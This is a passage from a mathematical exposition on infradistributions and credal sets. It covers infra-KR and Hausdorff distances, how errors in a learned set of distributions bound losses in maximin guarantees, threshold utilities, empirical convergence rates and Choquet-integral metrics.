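With b = ½, this equals c for every c up to 1, so the extra a-measure does not change the value on F. But at c = 100, the value is 50.5 instead of 100. The difference divided by c approaches ½ as c grows, and the distance is ½.

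### Comparison with the Hausdorff distance

An infradistribution is also a set of a-measures, so one could measure the Hausdorff distance between two of these sets instead. This requires a distance between single a-measures, for which Appel and Kosoy use the largest difference between the values that they give to any function in F. Because F contains −f whenever it contains f, this equals

max over f in F of |m(f) − m′(f)| + |b − b′|

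so the distance counts a change in the measure and a change in b separately and adds them. Appel and Kosoy proved that

Hausdorff distance ≤ infra-KR distance ≤ 2 × Hausdorff distance

A sequence of infradistributions thus converges in one of these distances exactly when it converges in the other.

Start with the second inequality, and let D be the Hausdorff distance between H and H′. Take any f in F and choose the a-measure (m, b) in H that gives it the lowest value, so that m(f) + b = h(f). Some (m′, b′) in H′ is within D of it. Then

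h′(f) ≤ m′(f) + b′ ≤ m(f) + b + D = h(f) + D

The same argument with H and H′ exchanged gives h(f) ≤ h′(f) + D, so h and h′ differ by at most D on F.

If f is too steep or too large to belong to F, let s be the larger of Lip(f) and ‖f‖. Then f/s is in F, but one cannot simply multiply its value by s, because that would multiply b as well. The correct value is

m(f) + b = s [ m(f/s) + b ] − (s − 1) b

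Replacing (m, b) with (m′, b′) changes the bracket by at most D. It also changes b by at most D, since b is the value that (m, b) assigns to the zero function, which is in F. The total change is therefore at most sD + (s − 1)D, which is less than 2sD. Dividing by s gives the bound of 2D on the infra-KR distance, so the factor of 2 comes from correcting for b.

For crisp infradistributions, no correction is necessary. The a-measures that determine their values have b = 0, so the change is at most sD and the infra-KR distance is at most D. Together with the first inequality, this makes the two distances equal. They also equal the Hausdorff distance between the credal sets, because upper completion adds the same upward direction to both sets. This recovers the identity for credal sets under the KR distance. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) uses the Wasserstein-1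 version to show that a process that brings the functionals closer together does the same to the credal sets.

The factor of 2 can be dropped for every infradistribution. The proof above allows the bracket and b to change by D each, but the distance between two a-measures is the sum of the change in the measure and the change in b. If m(f/s) changes by u and b changes by v, then u + v is at most D, so the value of f changes by at most su + v, which is at most sD because s is greater than 1. The infra-KR distance therefore never exceeds the Hausdorff distance, and by the first inequality they are always equal. In the one-outcome example, the a-measure with weight ½ is at distance ½ from the nearest a-measure with weight 1 and the same b. This distance equals the infra-KR distance.

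The first inequality is harder, since it requires finding an a-measure in H′ close to a given (m, b) in H. The function h can be pictured as a surface with height h(f) at each function f. Each a-measure in H corresponds to a plane that lies on or above this surface, and the plane for (m, b) is ψ(f) = m(f) + b. The proof must find another plane that lies on or above the surface h′ everywhere and stays within δ of ψ over the functions in F, where δ is the infra-KR distance.

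The new plane must pass between two convex regions. The lower region contains every point below the surface h′, every point more than δ below ψ over F, and all mixtures of these. The upper region contains every point at least δ above ψ over F. If the regions don't overlap, the Hahn–Banach theorem, which lets a flat surface separate convex sets even in infinitely many dimensions, gives a plane between them with the required properties.

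Suppose that the regions did overlap at some function f in F. Then f would be a mixture p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂, with f₁ in F and f₂ some other function, and comparing the heights gives

h′(f₂) − h(f₂) > δ (1 + p) / (1 − p)

But f₂ = (f − p f₁) / (1 − p), and both f and f₁ are in F, so the Lipschitz constant of f₂ and its largest absolute value are each at most (1 + p) / (1 − p). Then h′(f₂) − h(f₂) is at most δ (1 + p) / (1 − p), by the definition of the infra-KR distance. This contradicts the inequality above, so the regions don't overlap.

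### What convergence implies

Appel and Kosoy showed that the space of infradistributions is complete, like the space of lower expectations. Their proof takes the limit of the corresponding sets and checks that it satisfies each condition. For example, the limit is convex because any two of its points are limits of points in the sets, so any mixture of the two is a limit of mixtures in the sets. Completeness is useful for procedures that repeat a step many times, such as the search for a stationary infradistribution of an infra-Markov chain.

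The distance between two infradistributions depends on the metric chosen for outcomes, because that metric determines which functions are Lipschitz. But whether a sequence of infradistributions converges does not depend on this choice, as long as the metrics are complete and have the same convergent sequences of outcomes. The proof cuts each set off at a maximum value of b. The remaining set is compact, and Hausdorff convergence of compact sets depends only on which sequences of points converge.

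The size of an error can still depend heavily on the metric. On the real line, the distance between x and y could be |x − y| or |x³ − y³|. The point masses at 2 and 2.01 are 0.01 apart under the first metric and about 0.12 apart under the second. As n grows, the point masses at n and n + 1/n get closer under the first metric, but under the second their KR distance is always 2, the maximum. This is consistent with the theorem because neither sequence of point masses converges. But an error bound such as 0.01, or a rate at which a learner's error falls, is meaningless unless the distance between outcomes is specified.

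The most important result for the guarantee is that if a sequence of infradistributions converges to h in the infra-KR metric, then their values on every bounded continuous function f converge to h(f). For Lipschitz functions this follows directly from the definition, which also limits the error to the distance times max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖). A uniformly continuous function lies between two Lipschitz functions that are arbitrarily close together, so by monotonicity its value lies between theirs. For other bounded continuous functions, the proof uses a compact set of outcomes outside which all the infradistributions in the sequence have very little weight. The proof gives no rate of convergence for functions that aren't Lipschitz, so an agent with such a utility function knows that its worst-case value will converge but not how fast.

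The converse is false. In the one-outcome example, the infradistributions h_b(c) = min { c, c/2 + b } are a counterexample as b grows without limit. For any fixed c, the value is exactly c once b reaches c/2, so every value converges to that of the ordinary distribution. But the distance to that distribution is always ½, because for any b the extra a-measure still lowers the value at every c greater than 2b. In terms of sets, increasing b moves the a-measure (½, b) upward but no closer to any a-measure with weight 1.

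This failure does not invalidate the guarantee. An agent whose utilities lie in [0, 1] would act the same way under every h_b in the sequence as under the limit, even though the metric counts the difference between them as an error. A small infra-KR distance is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantees for Lipschitz utilities to be accurate.

Appel and Kosoy also worked out when every sequence drawn from a collection of infradistributions has a convergent subsequence. The total weight of the measures must have a common upper bound, and the same compact sets must hold nearly all the weight for every member of the collection. Also, for any tolerance, there must be a level of b such that deleting all a-measures above it and taking the upper completion again moves no member by more than the tolerance. The infradistributions h_b fail this last requirement. For example, deleting everything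 above level 10 from the one with b = 1,000 moves it by 0.495.

The problem with b does not arise for crisp infradistributions, so when the outcome space is compact, every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a crisp infradistribution. The converse therefore also holds for credal sets over a compact space, which extends Kroupa's result beyond finitely many outcomes.

### Why the functions are not limited to [0, 1]

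One can rescale any bounded utility to lie between 0 and 1, and the first version of the theory, from 2020, used only functions in that range. It defined the distance between two infradistributions as the largest difference between their values on these functions. Under this distance, h_b and the ordinary distribution are identical, which is enough for an agent with a bounded utility. But Appel and Kosoy switched to all bounded continuous functions when they developed the infra-KR metric, after Appel had spent about a month trying to get the narrower version to work.

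Upper completion made the extension difficult. If functions are never negative, adding weight to a measure never lowers the value of any function, so the standard set for an infradistribution must contain measures of unlimited weight, even at b = 0. It must also contain some signed measures, which give negative weight to some outcomes. For example, an a-measure can gain 0.3 of weight on H and lose 0.3 on T without lowering any value, as long as b rises by 0.3 to cover the largest possible loss. Cutting such a set off at a maximum b doesn't make it compact, but nearly all the proofs about the metric rely on getting a compact set this way. Also, for signed measures, convergence in KR distance is no longer equivalent to convergence of the integral of every bounded continuous function.

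Allowing all bounded functions rules out both kinds of addition. Extra weight on H lowers the value of any function that is negative there, and the signed change above lowers the value of a function that is 0 on H and 2 on T. Only an increase in b can be added without lowering the value of some function, so setting a maximum b makes the set compact.

The switch makes the normalisation less natural, since 0 and 1 are no longer the worst and best possible utilities, and one could just as well fix the value of −1. The new infradistributions also contain details, such as the value of h_b at c = 100, that don't affect an agent whose utilities stay between 0 and 1. Appel suggested treating infradistributions as the same whenever they agree on functions into [0, 1], but did not know whether the resulting space would behave well.

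## How much of the guarantee survives when the set is slightly wrong?

For a fixed action, a small error in the set can lower the guarantee by only a small amount. Let A be the true set, B the learned set, and u the utility that the action gives in each outcome. With distances in total variation,

E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u] − R × d(A → B)

where R is the range of u, its largest value minus its smallest. The left side is what the action really guarantees, and E_B[u] is the guarantee that the agent calculates.

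The proof starts with P, the distribution in A under which the action does worst. Some Q in B lies within d(A → B) of P. Turning Q into P requires moving an amount of probability equal to their total variation distance, and each unit moved changes the expected utility by at most R. So E_P[u] is at least E_Q[u] − R × d(A → B). Since Q belongs to B, E_Q[u] is at least E_B[u], and the bound follows.

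In the running example, R is 1 and the true interval [0.3, 0.6] is at a one-sided distance of 0.05 from the learned interval [0.35, 0.7]. The guarantee calculated from the learned interval is 0.35, so the true guarantee is at least 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, and here it is exactly 0.30. The argument works for any sets, convex or not. For closed convex sets, Cattaneo's identity also implies that some utility loses the full amount, so no smaller constant works for every utility.

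With the KR distance, the constant is the larger of Lip(u) and ‖u‖ instead of R. Adding a number to u adds the same number to both guarantees, so the gap between them stays the same. One can therefore often reduce the constant by centring u around zero, which brings ‖u‖ down to R/2. For a utility that varies between 1,000 and 1,001, centring reduces ‖u‖ from 1,001 to 0.5.

Suppose an outcome is known only to lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it can't exceed 0.9. The one-sided distance from the true set to the learned set is 1 in total variation and 0.1 in KR distance. Suppose also that utility is 1 for outcomes up to 0.8, then falls linearly to 0 at outcome 1, with a slope of 5. The agent calculates a guarantee of 0.5, the utility at 0.9, but the true guarantee is 0. The KR bound on the loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the actual loss. The total variation bound is 1, which is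 uninformative because utility only ranges from 0 to 1. A gentler slope would mean a smaller loss. The KR bound doesn't apply to a utility that jumps at a threshold, because such a utility has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### The bound for infradistributions

If h is the true infradistribution and h′ the learned one, the definition of the infra-KR metric gives

h(u) ≥ h′(u) − max(1, Lip(u), ‖u‖) × d(h, h′)

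One can replace d(h, h′) with the one-sided distance from the true set of a-measures to the learned set, by the same argument as for credal sets.

An infradistribution can be wrong even if all its probabilities are right. In the coin example, after the coin shows heads, the agent should use h(f) = min { f(H) + 0.5, f(T) }. Suppose it misremembers the reward for a correct answer after tails in COPY as 1.1 instead of 1. It then uses h′(f) = min { f(H) + 0.6, f(T) }. The two sets contain the same measures and differ only in b, and the distance between them is 0.1. For the answer "tails", the agent calculates a value of 0.6 when the true value is 0.5.

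The constant is never below 1, because shrinking the utilities reduces the effect of an error in m but not that of an error in b. Centring the utility cannot reduce the constant, since adding a number to f need not add the same number to h(f). In the one-outcome example with b = ½, raising the utility from 1 to 100 raises the error from 0 to 49.5.

### What each direction of error costs

The bound for a fixed action uses only the distance from the true set to the learned set. If the learned set contains the true one, this distance is zero and the calculated guarantee holds in full, however wide the learned set is. The distance in the other direction, from the learned set to the true one, limits only how far the agent underestimates its guarantee.

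Either error can lead the agent to choose a worse action. In each row below, the true interval is [0.3, 0.6], and the agent chooses between the risky action, which is worth 1 on success, and a sure payment.

| Learned interval | Certain payment | Agent's choice | Calculated guarantee | True guarantee | Best available guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.35, 0.7] | 0.32 | Risky action | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
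| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.39 | Risky action | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| [0.2, 0.8] | 0.21 | Payment | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The agents in the last two rows both end up 0.09 below the best available guarantee, but only the agent with the wide interval is sure to get what it calculated. This difference matters when someone relies on the calculated value. Suppose a firm pays 0.38 per attempt because it believes each attempt will bring in at least 0.40 on average. It expects to gain at least 20 over 1,000 attempts, but if the success probability is really 0.3, it loses 80 on average.

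An agent that knows an upper limit δ on the distance from the true set to its own can correct for the error by subtracting Rδ from each calculated guarantee. In the first row, δ is 0.05. The risky action has a range of 1, so its guarantee falls to 0.30, while the certain payment has a range of 0 and keeps its guarantee of 0.32. The agent now chooses the certain payment. This correction makes every calculated guarantee true, but it requires knowing δ, and whether a learner can control this direction of error is a separate question.

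### The loss from choosing with the wrong set

Now let the agent compare many actions, each with its own true set and learned set. Let δ be the largest distance from a true set to the corresponding learned set, let η be the largest distance the other way, and let c be a constant large enough for every action's utility. Then

true guarantee of the chosen action
≥ its calculated guarantee − cδ
≥ calculated guarantee of the truly best action − cδ
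≥ true guarantee of the truly best action − cη − cδ

The middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest calculated guarantee. So a maximin agent loses at most c(δ + η) by using the learned sets, and at most 2c times the largest Hausdorff distance.

In the running example, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, so the bound is 0.15, but picking the risky action lowers the agent's guaranteed payoff by only 0.02. The agent may still gain from that choice. If the success probability is really 0.5, the risky action earns 0.5 on average.

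The loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound if the agent overestimates one action's guarantee and underestimates another's. Suppose the alternative to the risky action is no longer a certain payment, but an action that pays 1.049 on failure and 0.049 on success. This action guarantees 0.449 over the true interval, but the agent calculates 0.349 and still prefers the risky action, which guarantees only 0.30, so the loss is 0.149.

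The sets have to be accurate for every action the agent might choose, not just on average, because choosing the action with the highest calculated guarantee tends to select overestimates. Suppose 999 actions each guarantee a success probability of 0.5, and the agent has exactly the right set for each. For one more action, the success probability could be anything from 0 to 1, but the agent has learned the interval [0.9, 1]. The one-sided distance is 0.9 for this action and averages 0.0009 over all 1,000 actions. The agent chooses this action because its calculated guarantee is 0.9, but its true guarantee is 0.

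Underestimates are less dangerous. The last step of the derivation uses the distance from the learned set to the true set only for the truly best action, so the agent can underestimate any number of other actions without weakening the guarantee. If several actions are nearly as good as the best, the agent only needs to avoid underestimating one of them by much.

Distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, uses the same bounds. It minimises the worst-case expected loss over an "ambiguity set" of distributions. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) collects several of the field's stability results. In terms of utilities, one result is that the maximin values under two ambiguity sets differ by at most the Hausdorff distance between the sets. No constant appears because the distance between two distributions is defined as the largest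 difference in expected utility over the available actions.

That distance ignores errors that don't matter for the decision. Suppose an agent knows that 30 of the 100 marbles in Halpern's bag are red, but wrongly believes that at most 20 are blue, when up to 70 may be. The Hausdorff distance based on total variation is 0.5. If the agent can only bet for or against red, its guarantees are exact, and the distance defined by the available actions is zero. But a new kind of bet can change that distance, so the set's error has to be measured again for each new decision.

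The same reasoning works for continuous-time control. In *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), a controller acts at every instant and nature chooses from a set of distributions. At each instant, replacing one set with another changes the worst case by at most a Lipschitz constant times the Hausdorff distance between the sets. This holds whether the controller or nature moves first, because if two functions differ by at most e everywhere, their maxima differ by at most e, and so do their minima.

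### The value is continuous but the choice can jump

The maximin value never changes by more than the largest change in any action's guarantee, but the action that attains it can change abruptly. Let the learned interval be [x, 0.6] and the certain payment 0.32. The value is the larger of x and 0.32, so it changes continuously with x, but the agent switches from the payment to the risky action as x rises from 0.319 to 0.321. Near the switch, the two actions have almost the same calculated guarantee, but the choice between them may greatly affect other things, such as how much the reward varies or whether anyone can predict what the agent will do.

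*On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* reports a case like this from a simulated portfolio problem with four stock indices. The ambiguity set was a total variation ball, which contains all distributions within a given radius of the observed distribution. When the radius increased from 0.086 to 0.092, the pattern of investments changed. Under the paper's own method, which mixes the observed distribution with a worst case in adjustable proportions, the investments shifted gradually.

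A large enough gap between the guarantees of the best and second-best actions prevents the jump. If the best action's true guarantee exceeds every other action's by more than c(δ + η), the agent must choose it, since any other choice would lose more than the bound allows. In the running example, the gap is only 0.02. The agent would have chosen correctly if it had put the lower end of the interval below 0.32.

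If the actions form a continuum, such as the amount to invest, there is usually no such gap. But the agent's choice is still close to the best one if the guarantee falls off quickly enough around it. In another of the results that *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* collects, the guarantee falls by at least τ times the squared distance from the best action. If H is the Hausdorff distance between the sets, the chosen action is then within √(3H/τ) of a best one. The proof is short. The chosen action loses at most 2H, and an action further away would lose more than 3H. (The same argument gives the slightly better √(2H/τ).)

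For example, a forecaster names a probability x for success and receives 1 minus the squared difference between x and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the success probability lies in [0.1, 0.4], the worst case for any forecast below 0.5 is a success probability of 0.4. The best forecast is also 0.4, which guarantees an expected score of 0.76, and τ is 1. A forecaster who has learned [0.1, 0.45] instead will forecast 0.45, which guarantees 0.7575 over the true set, a loss of 0.0025.

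Here H is 0.05, so the theorem allows the forecast to move by up to 0.39, although it actually moves by 0.05. The bound is loose because it covers errors that differ from action to action. If every guarantee could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, a forecast of 0.085 could look better than 0.4. In the example, the error in the interval affects neighbouring forecasts almost equally, so it can't produce such a jump.

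Even without a rate, the choice converges in a weaker sense. As the learned sets approach the true ones, the agent's loss goes to zero, so the limit of any convergent sequence of chosen actions is a best action. This holds only if an action's true guarantee varies continuously with the action, which can fail if the credal set changes abruptly from one action to the next. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies a similar problem in finance, where the uncertainty set can depend on the investment. If the set changes at most in proportion to the investment's payoffs, so does the worst-case risk, and the optimal actions are stable.

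Asking for all the nearly optimal actions instead of the best one also avoids the jump. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) studies problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, where some coefficients are known only to lie in a set. The optimal value and the set of solutions whose value is within ε of it change at most in proportion to the Hausdorff distance between the coefficient sets, with a constant that can be calculated. The paper has only qualitative results for the exactly optimal solutions.

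The running example behaves the same way if the agent can randomise. Let q be the probability that it takes the risky action, and let it accept any q whose calculated guarantee is within 0.01 of the best. If the lower end of its interval is 0.30, it accepts any q from 0 to 0.5. As the lower end rises to 0.31, this range grows to include every q, and it stays that way until 0.33. Above 0.33, the agent starts to reject the smallest values of q, and at 0.35 it accepts only q from 2/3 to 1. The exactly optimal q jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.32. A smaller tolerance makes the acceptable range change faster, and with a tolerance of zero the jump returns.

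### Other decision rules

Many people who use credal sets don't choose by maximin. Troffaes (2007), in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*, studied two rules that may accept several options. Under *E-admissibility*, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility for at least one distribution in the set. Under *maximality*, it is acceptable unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but some maximal options aren't E-admissible.

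In the running example, both rules accept both actions over the true interval, because the risky action is better if p is above 0.32 and the payment is better if p is below 0.32. Over the learned interval [0.35, 0.7], the risky action is always better, so both rules reject the payment. The set of acceptable actions can therefore change abruptly, just as the maximin choice can.

Troffaes dealt with this by allowing a tolerance. An option is acceptable within a tolerance γ if, under some distribution in the set, it falls short of the best option by at most γ times the largest range of any option's utility. For maximality, the comparison is with one alternative at a time, and the distribution may differ between alternatives. Suppose that one approximates every utility to within a fraction ε of its range, and the credal set to within δ in both directions. For small errors, the theorem then says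 approximately that

- every option that is acceptable in the original problem is acceptable in the approximate one within a tolerance of 2(ε + δ), and
- every option that is acceptable in the approximate problem within that tolerance is acceptable in the original one within 4(ε + δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the tolerances are 6% and 12%. As in the maximin bound, the factor of 2 arises because the error can lower one option's value while raising another's. Troffaes measures δ as the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Half this sum is enough to bound the change in expected utility, so the tolerances could be about 4% and 8%.

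The two directions of error also have separate effects here. The proof of the first statement needs a nearby distribution in the learned set for each one in the true set. If part of the true set is far from the learned set, the agent may discard options it should have kept. The proof of the second statement needs the reverse. If part of the learned set is far from the true set, the agent may keep options it should have discarded. In the running example, the distance from true to learned is 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees that the agent keeps the payment, although 0.03 would have been enough.

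Unlike maximin, E-admissibility can give different answers for a set and its convex hull. Suppose the agent can bet on success, bet on failure, or take a certain 0.52. If p is known to be either 0.3 or 0.6, the certain payment is never the best option, because betting on failure is worth 0.7 in the first case and betting on success is worth 0.6 in the second. If p may be anything between 0.3 and 0.6, the payment is the best option when p is 0.5. The payment is maximal for both sets, and maximin chooses it for both. The Hausdorff distance between the two-point set and the interval is 0.15, but it falls to zero when convex hulls are taken, which is safe for guarantees because they are the same for a set and its hull. E-admissibility can differ between the two, so the distance must be measured between the original sets.

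Approximation may therefore require many distributions. To represent an arbitrary credal set by a finite list of distributions with δ = 0.1, Troffaes needs up to about 13,000 distributions for four outcomes, 6 billion for eight, and 10²¹ for sixteen. If there are infinitely many outcomes, one must first group them. With two options and ε = 0.1, this can take 121 groups, and the upper limit is then around 10¹⁷⁴ distributions. These limits are for sets with no helpful structure, and many real problems need far fewer distributions. For maximality and maximin, it is enough to approximate the corners of the closed convex hull, which for an interval of success probabilities means two distributions.

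## Which utilities and which distances break the continuity?

If a utility has a jump, a guarantee can be wrong by the utility's full range even when the learned set is very close to the true one in KR distance. Suppose the outcome is a number x, and the utility is 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The true set contains only the point mass at 0, and the learned set contains only the point mass at 1/n. The KR distance between them is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The agent calculates a guarantee of 1 for every n, but the true guarantee is 0.

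The KR bound on the loss doesn't cover such utilities, but many goals have a threshold, such as keeping a bridge standing or making a payment by a deadline.

### Success on a closed set

The utility's value exactly at the threshold matters. Suppose x = 0 also counts as success, so the utility is 1 on the closed set x ≥ 0. An agent that learns the point mass at 1/n still calculates a guarantee of 1, which is now correct. If it learns the point mass at −1/n, it calculates 0 when the true guarantee is 1. It may then reject a good action, but it isn't relying on a guarantee that fails.

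More generally, a utility u is *upper semicontinuous* if, whenever outcomes approach a point x and their utilities converge, the limit of the utilities is at most u(x). A utility that is 1 on a closed set and 0 elsewhere qualifies, because a limit of successes is itself a success. Let u be bounded and upper semicontinuous, and let the one-sided KR distance from the true set A to the learned sets B₁, B₂, … tend to 0. Then the calculated guarantees can't overstate the true one in the limit:

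lim sup E_Bₙ[u] ≤ E_A[u]

The left side is the largest value that any subsequence of the calculated guarantees approaches. For the proof, define a function for each k by

u_k(x) = sup over y of [ u(y) − k × (distance from x to y) ]

This function is k-Lipschitz and never below u, and it decreases to u at every point as k grows. Take any P in A. Its distance to Bₙ tends to 0, so some distributions Qₙ in Bₙ approach P. They satisfy

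E_Bₙ[u] ≤ E_Qₙ[u] ≤ E_Qₙ[u_k]

As n grows, the right side tends to E_P[u_k], because u_k is bounded and Lipschitz. As k grows, E_P[u_k] falls to E_P[u]. The lim sup is therefore at most E_P[u] for every P in A, and so at most E_A[u].

The proof uses only the weak convergence of Qₙ to P, so any other distance with the same convergent sequences would also work, such as the Prokhorov metric, which *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* also uses to build a Hausdorff distance. If the utility isn't upper semicontinuous, the conclusion still holds when the worst distribution in the true set gives zero probability to the points where the utility jumps.

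But the result doesn't bound the error for any particular learned set. If the learned set contains only the point mass at 0 and the true set only the point mass at −0.001, the agent calculates a worst-case expected utility of 1 but gets 0. With more learning it will eventually correct this, but a bound of 0.001 on the KR distance isn't enough to establish whether it already has.

### Replacing the jump with a slope

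To get a margin, the agent can replace the threshold utility u with a Lipschitz function that is never above it. For success at x above 0, one choice is

v(x) = min(1, x/δ) for x above 0, and 0 otherwise

This function climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = δ, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/δ. If d is the one-sided KR distance from the true set to the learned set and δ is at most 1, then

E_A[u] ≥ E_A[v] ≥ E_B[v] − d/δ

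With δ = 0.1, a set error of 0.01 thus takes 0.1 off the guarantee. The agent also loses some credit for outcomes between 0 and δ, which count as full successes under u but only as partial ones under v. A smaller δ reduces this loss of credit but increases the deduction for set error. The table shows this trade-off for a learned set that contains only the uniform distribution on [0, 1], with d = 0.01. The calculated guarantee for the original utility over this set is 1.

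| δ | Calculated guarantee for v | Cost of the set error | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.141 | 0.929 | 0.071 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

No method could guarantee a probability of success above 0.859 here. If we move to 0 all the probability that the uniform distribution puts between 0 and 0.141, the KR distance from the uniform distribution is about 0.01 (0.141²/2), and the probability of success is 0.859.

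The slope can also change which action the agent prefers. Suppose one action always gives x = 0.01, and another gives 0.2 with probability 0.97 and 0 otherwise. Under the threshold utility, the calculated guarantees are 1 and 0.97. Under v with δ = 0.1, they are 0.1 and 0.97, so the agent now picks the second action. This is sensible if the sets may be off by 0.01. Such an error could turn every success of the first action into a failure, but could lower the second action's probability of success by at most 0.05.

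### Total variation and sampled data

The total variation bound on the loss covers every bounded utility, including those with jumps, but an agent's estimate may never get close to the truth in this distance. Suppose the true set contains a single distribution P, and the agent draws n independent samples from it. The *empirical distribution* gives each sample a probability of 1/n. If P is continuous, like the uniform distribution on [0, 1], then P gives the sampled outcomes a total probability of 0, while the empirical distribution gives them 1, so the total variation distance between the two is 1 however many samples the agent draws. For a utility that is 1 on the sampled outcomes and 0 elsewhere, the agent would calculate a guarantee of 1 from the empirical distribution, when the true guarantee is 0.

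If an agent can assume that P has a smooth density, it can spread each sample over its neighbourhood, and the total variation distance may then shrink. The distance also shrinks if there are only K possible outcomes, since its expected value after n samples is at most ½√(K/n). About 100 samples per outcome are therefore enough to keep the expected distance to 0.05. But 30 binary observations have more than a billion possible histories, so by this bound the agent would need over 100 billion samples.

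The KR distance from the empirical distribution to P tends to 0, but slowly if the outcomes have many dimensions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives rates for the Wasserstein-1 distance when each outcome is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The KR distance is never larger than the Wasserstein-1 distance, and for fixed d it shrinks at the same rate. The sample sizes below ignore constant factors.

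| Dimension d | Expected error | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | (log n / n)^(1/2) | 650 | 120,000 |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

Dividing the cube of possible outcomes into 2n small cubes shows why dimension matters. The n samples leave at least half of them empty. If P is uniform, at least half its probability is in the empty cubes, and most of that is some distance from any sample. The side of a small cube is (2n)^(−1/d), which, when d is large, shrinks very slowly as n grows.

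The upper bound comes from comparing the two distributions at several scales. At scale j, the space is divided into 2^(dj) cubes of side 2^(−j), and the errors in their probabilities add up to about √(2^(dj)/n). Correcting these errors requires moving probability a distance of about 2^(−j), so each scale contributes about 2^((d/2 − 1)j)/√n to the bound. This contribution shrinks at finer scales in one dimension, where coarse errors dominate, and grows in three or more dimensions, where fine errors dominate. In two dimensions every scale contributes equally, and summing over the scales gives the logarithm.

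A better estimator can't avoid this. *Statistical optimal transport* proves that when d is at least 3, every method of estimating P from n samples has an expected Wasserstein-1 error of at least (2n)^(−1/d)/16 for some P. But many distributions are easier to learn than the worst one. According to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017), the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension. If the outcomes have 100 coordinates but all lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3).

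The argument from scales also applies to histories. Suppose again that the distance between two histories is 2^(−j) if they first differ at step j. With binary observations, there are about 2^j cases to tell apart at scale j, as on a line, so the KR error shrinks like n^(−1/2), however long the histories are. With eight possible observations per step, there are 8^j cases, as in three dimensions, and the rate is n^(−1/3). Both rates assume n independent samples, each a complete history, and an agent that lives through only one history doesn't have these.

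If outcomes are unbounded, the Wasserstein-1 rate also depends on how common extreme outcomes are. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give examples on the real line where extreme outcomes are common enough to slow the rate to n^(−1/3). In these examples, the samples usually miss a very distant region with a probability of only about 1/n, but missing it barely affects the KR distance.

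### Event probabilities are not enough

Comparing credal sets only by the lowest probability that each gives to each event, rather than by their lower expectations for many functions, can miss a real error. For single distributions, comparing event probabilities loses nothing, because total variation distance is defined by events.

In an example with three outcomes, the learned set is the line segment from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the true set contains every distribution that satisfies the segment's bounds on events. The bounds on single outcomes are 0.2 to 0.4 for the first probability, 0.3 to 0.4 for the second, and 0.2 to 0.5 for the third. The bounds on pairs of outcomes follow from these. The true set is a parallelogram with the segment as a diagonal, and its other two corners are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

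Now let the utilities of the three outcomes be 1, 0 and 2/3. The expected utility is 0.533 at both ends of the segment and therefore everywhere on it. At the corner (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) it is 0.467, the lowest value over the parallelogram. An agent that has learned the segment would choose this action over a sure utility of 0.5, although the action guarantees only 0.467.

The two sets agree on the lowest and highest probability of every event, so any distance that uses only these bounds is zero. The Hausdorff distance based on total variation is 0.067, equal to the error in the guarantee. The two sets from Halpern that agree on every event have a larger gap between their guarantees, a quarter of the utility's range. With only two outcomes, sets with the same event bounds have the same guarantee, because a credal set is then an interval of success probabilities and the bounds are its endpoints.

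### Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define a family of distances that has this weakness for some credal sets but not for others. They work with *capacities*, which assign each event a number from 0 to 1 and never assign an event a smaller number than any part of it. The numbers needn't add up as probabilities do. One example is a *lower probability*, which assigns each event its lowest probability over a credal set.

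To average a function f with respect to a capacity ν, they use the *Choquet integral*:

∮ f dν = min f + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt

where t runs from the smallest value of f to the largest, and ν(f ≥ t) is the capacity of the event that f is at least t. The distance between two capacities ν and μ is then the largest value of

| ∮ f dν − ∮ f dμ |

over a chosen class of functions. For single distributions, the Choquet integral is the ordinary expectation, so the right class gives back the total variation or KR distance.

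In the three-outcome example, the event that utility is at least t consists of outcomes 1 and 3 for t up to 2/3, and only outcome 1 for larger t. The lowest probabilities of these events are 0.6 and 0.2, so the Choquet integral is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2, or 0.467. This equals the guarantee over the parallelogram but is lower than the guarantee over the segment. On the segment, outcomes 1 and 3 together are least likely at one end, and outcome 1 is least likely at the other. The Choquet integral uses the worst distribution for each t separately, whereas a lower expectation uses the same distribution for every t.

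For the same reason, the Choquet integral never exceeds the lower expectation, as Chau and colleagues prove. An agent that knows the true event bounds can therefore safely use the integral to calculate guarantees, although these may be too pessimistic. But using the distance to judge a learned set is dangerous, because the distance between the segment and the parallelogram is zero for every class of functions.

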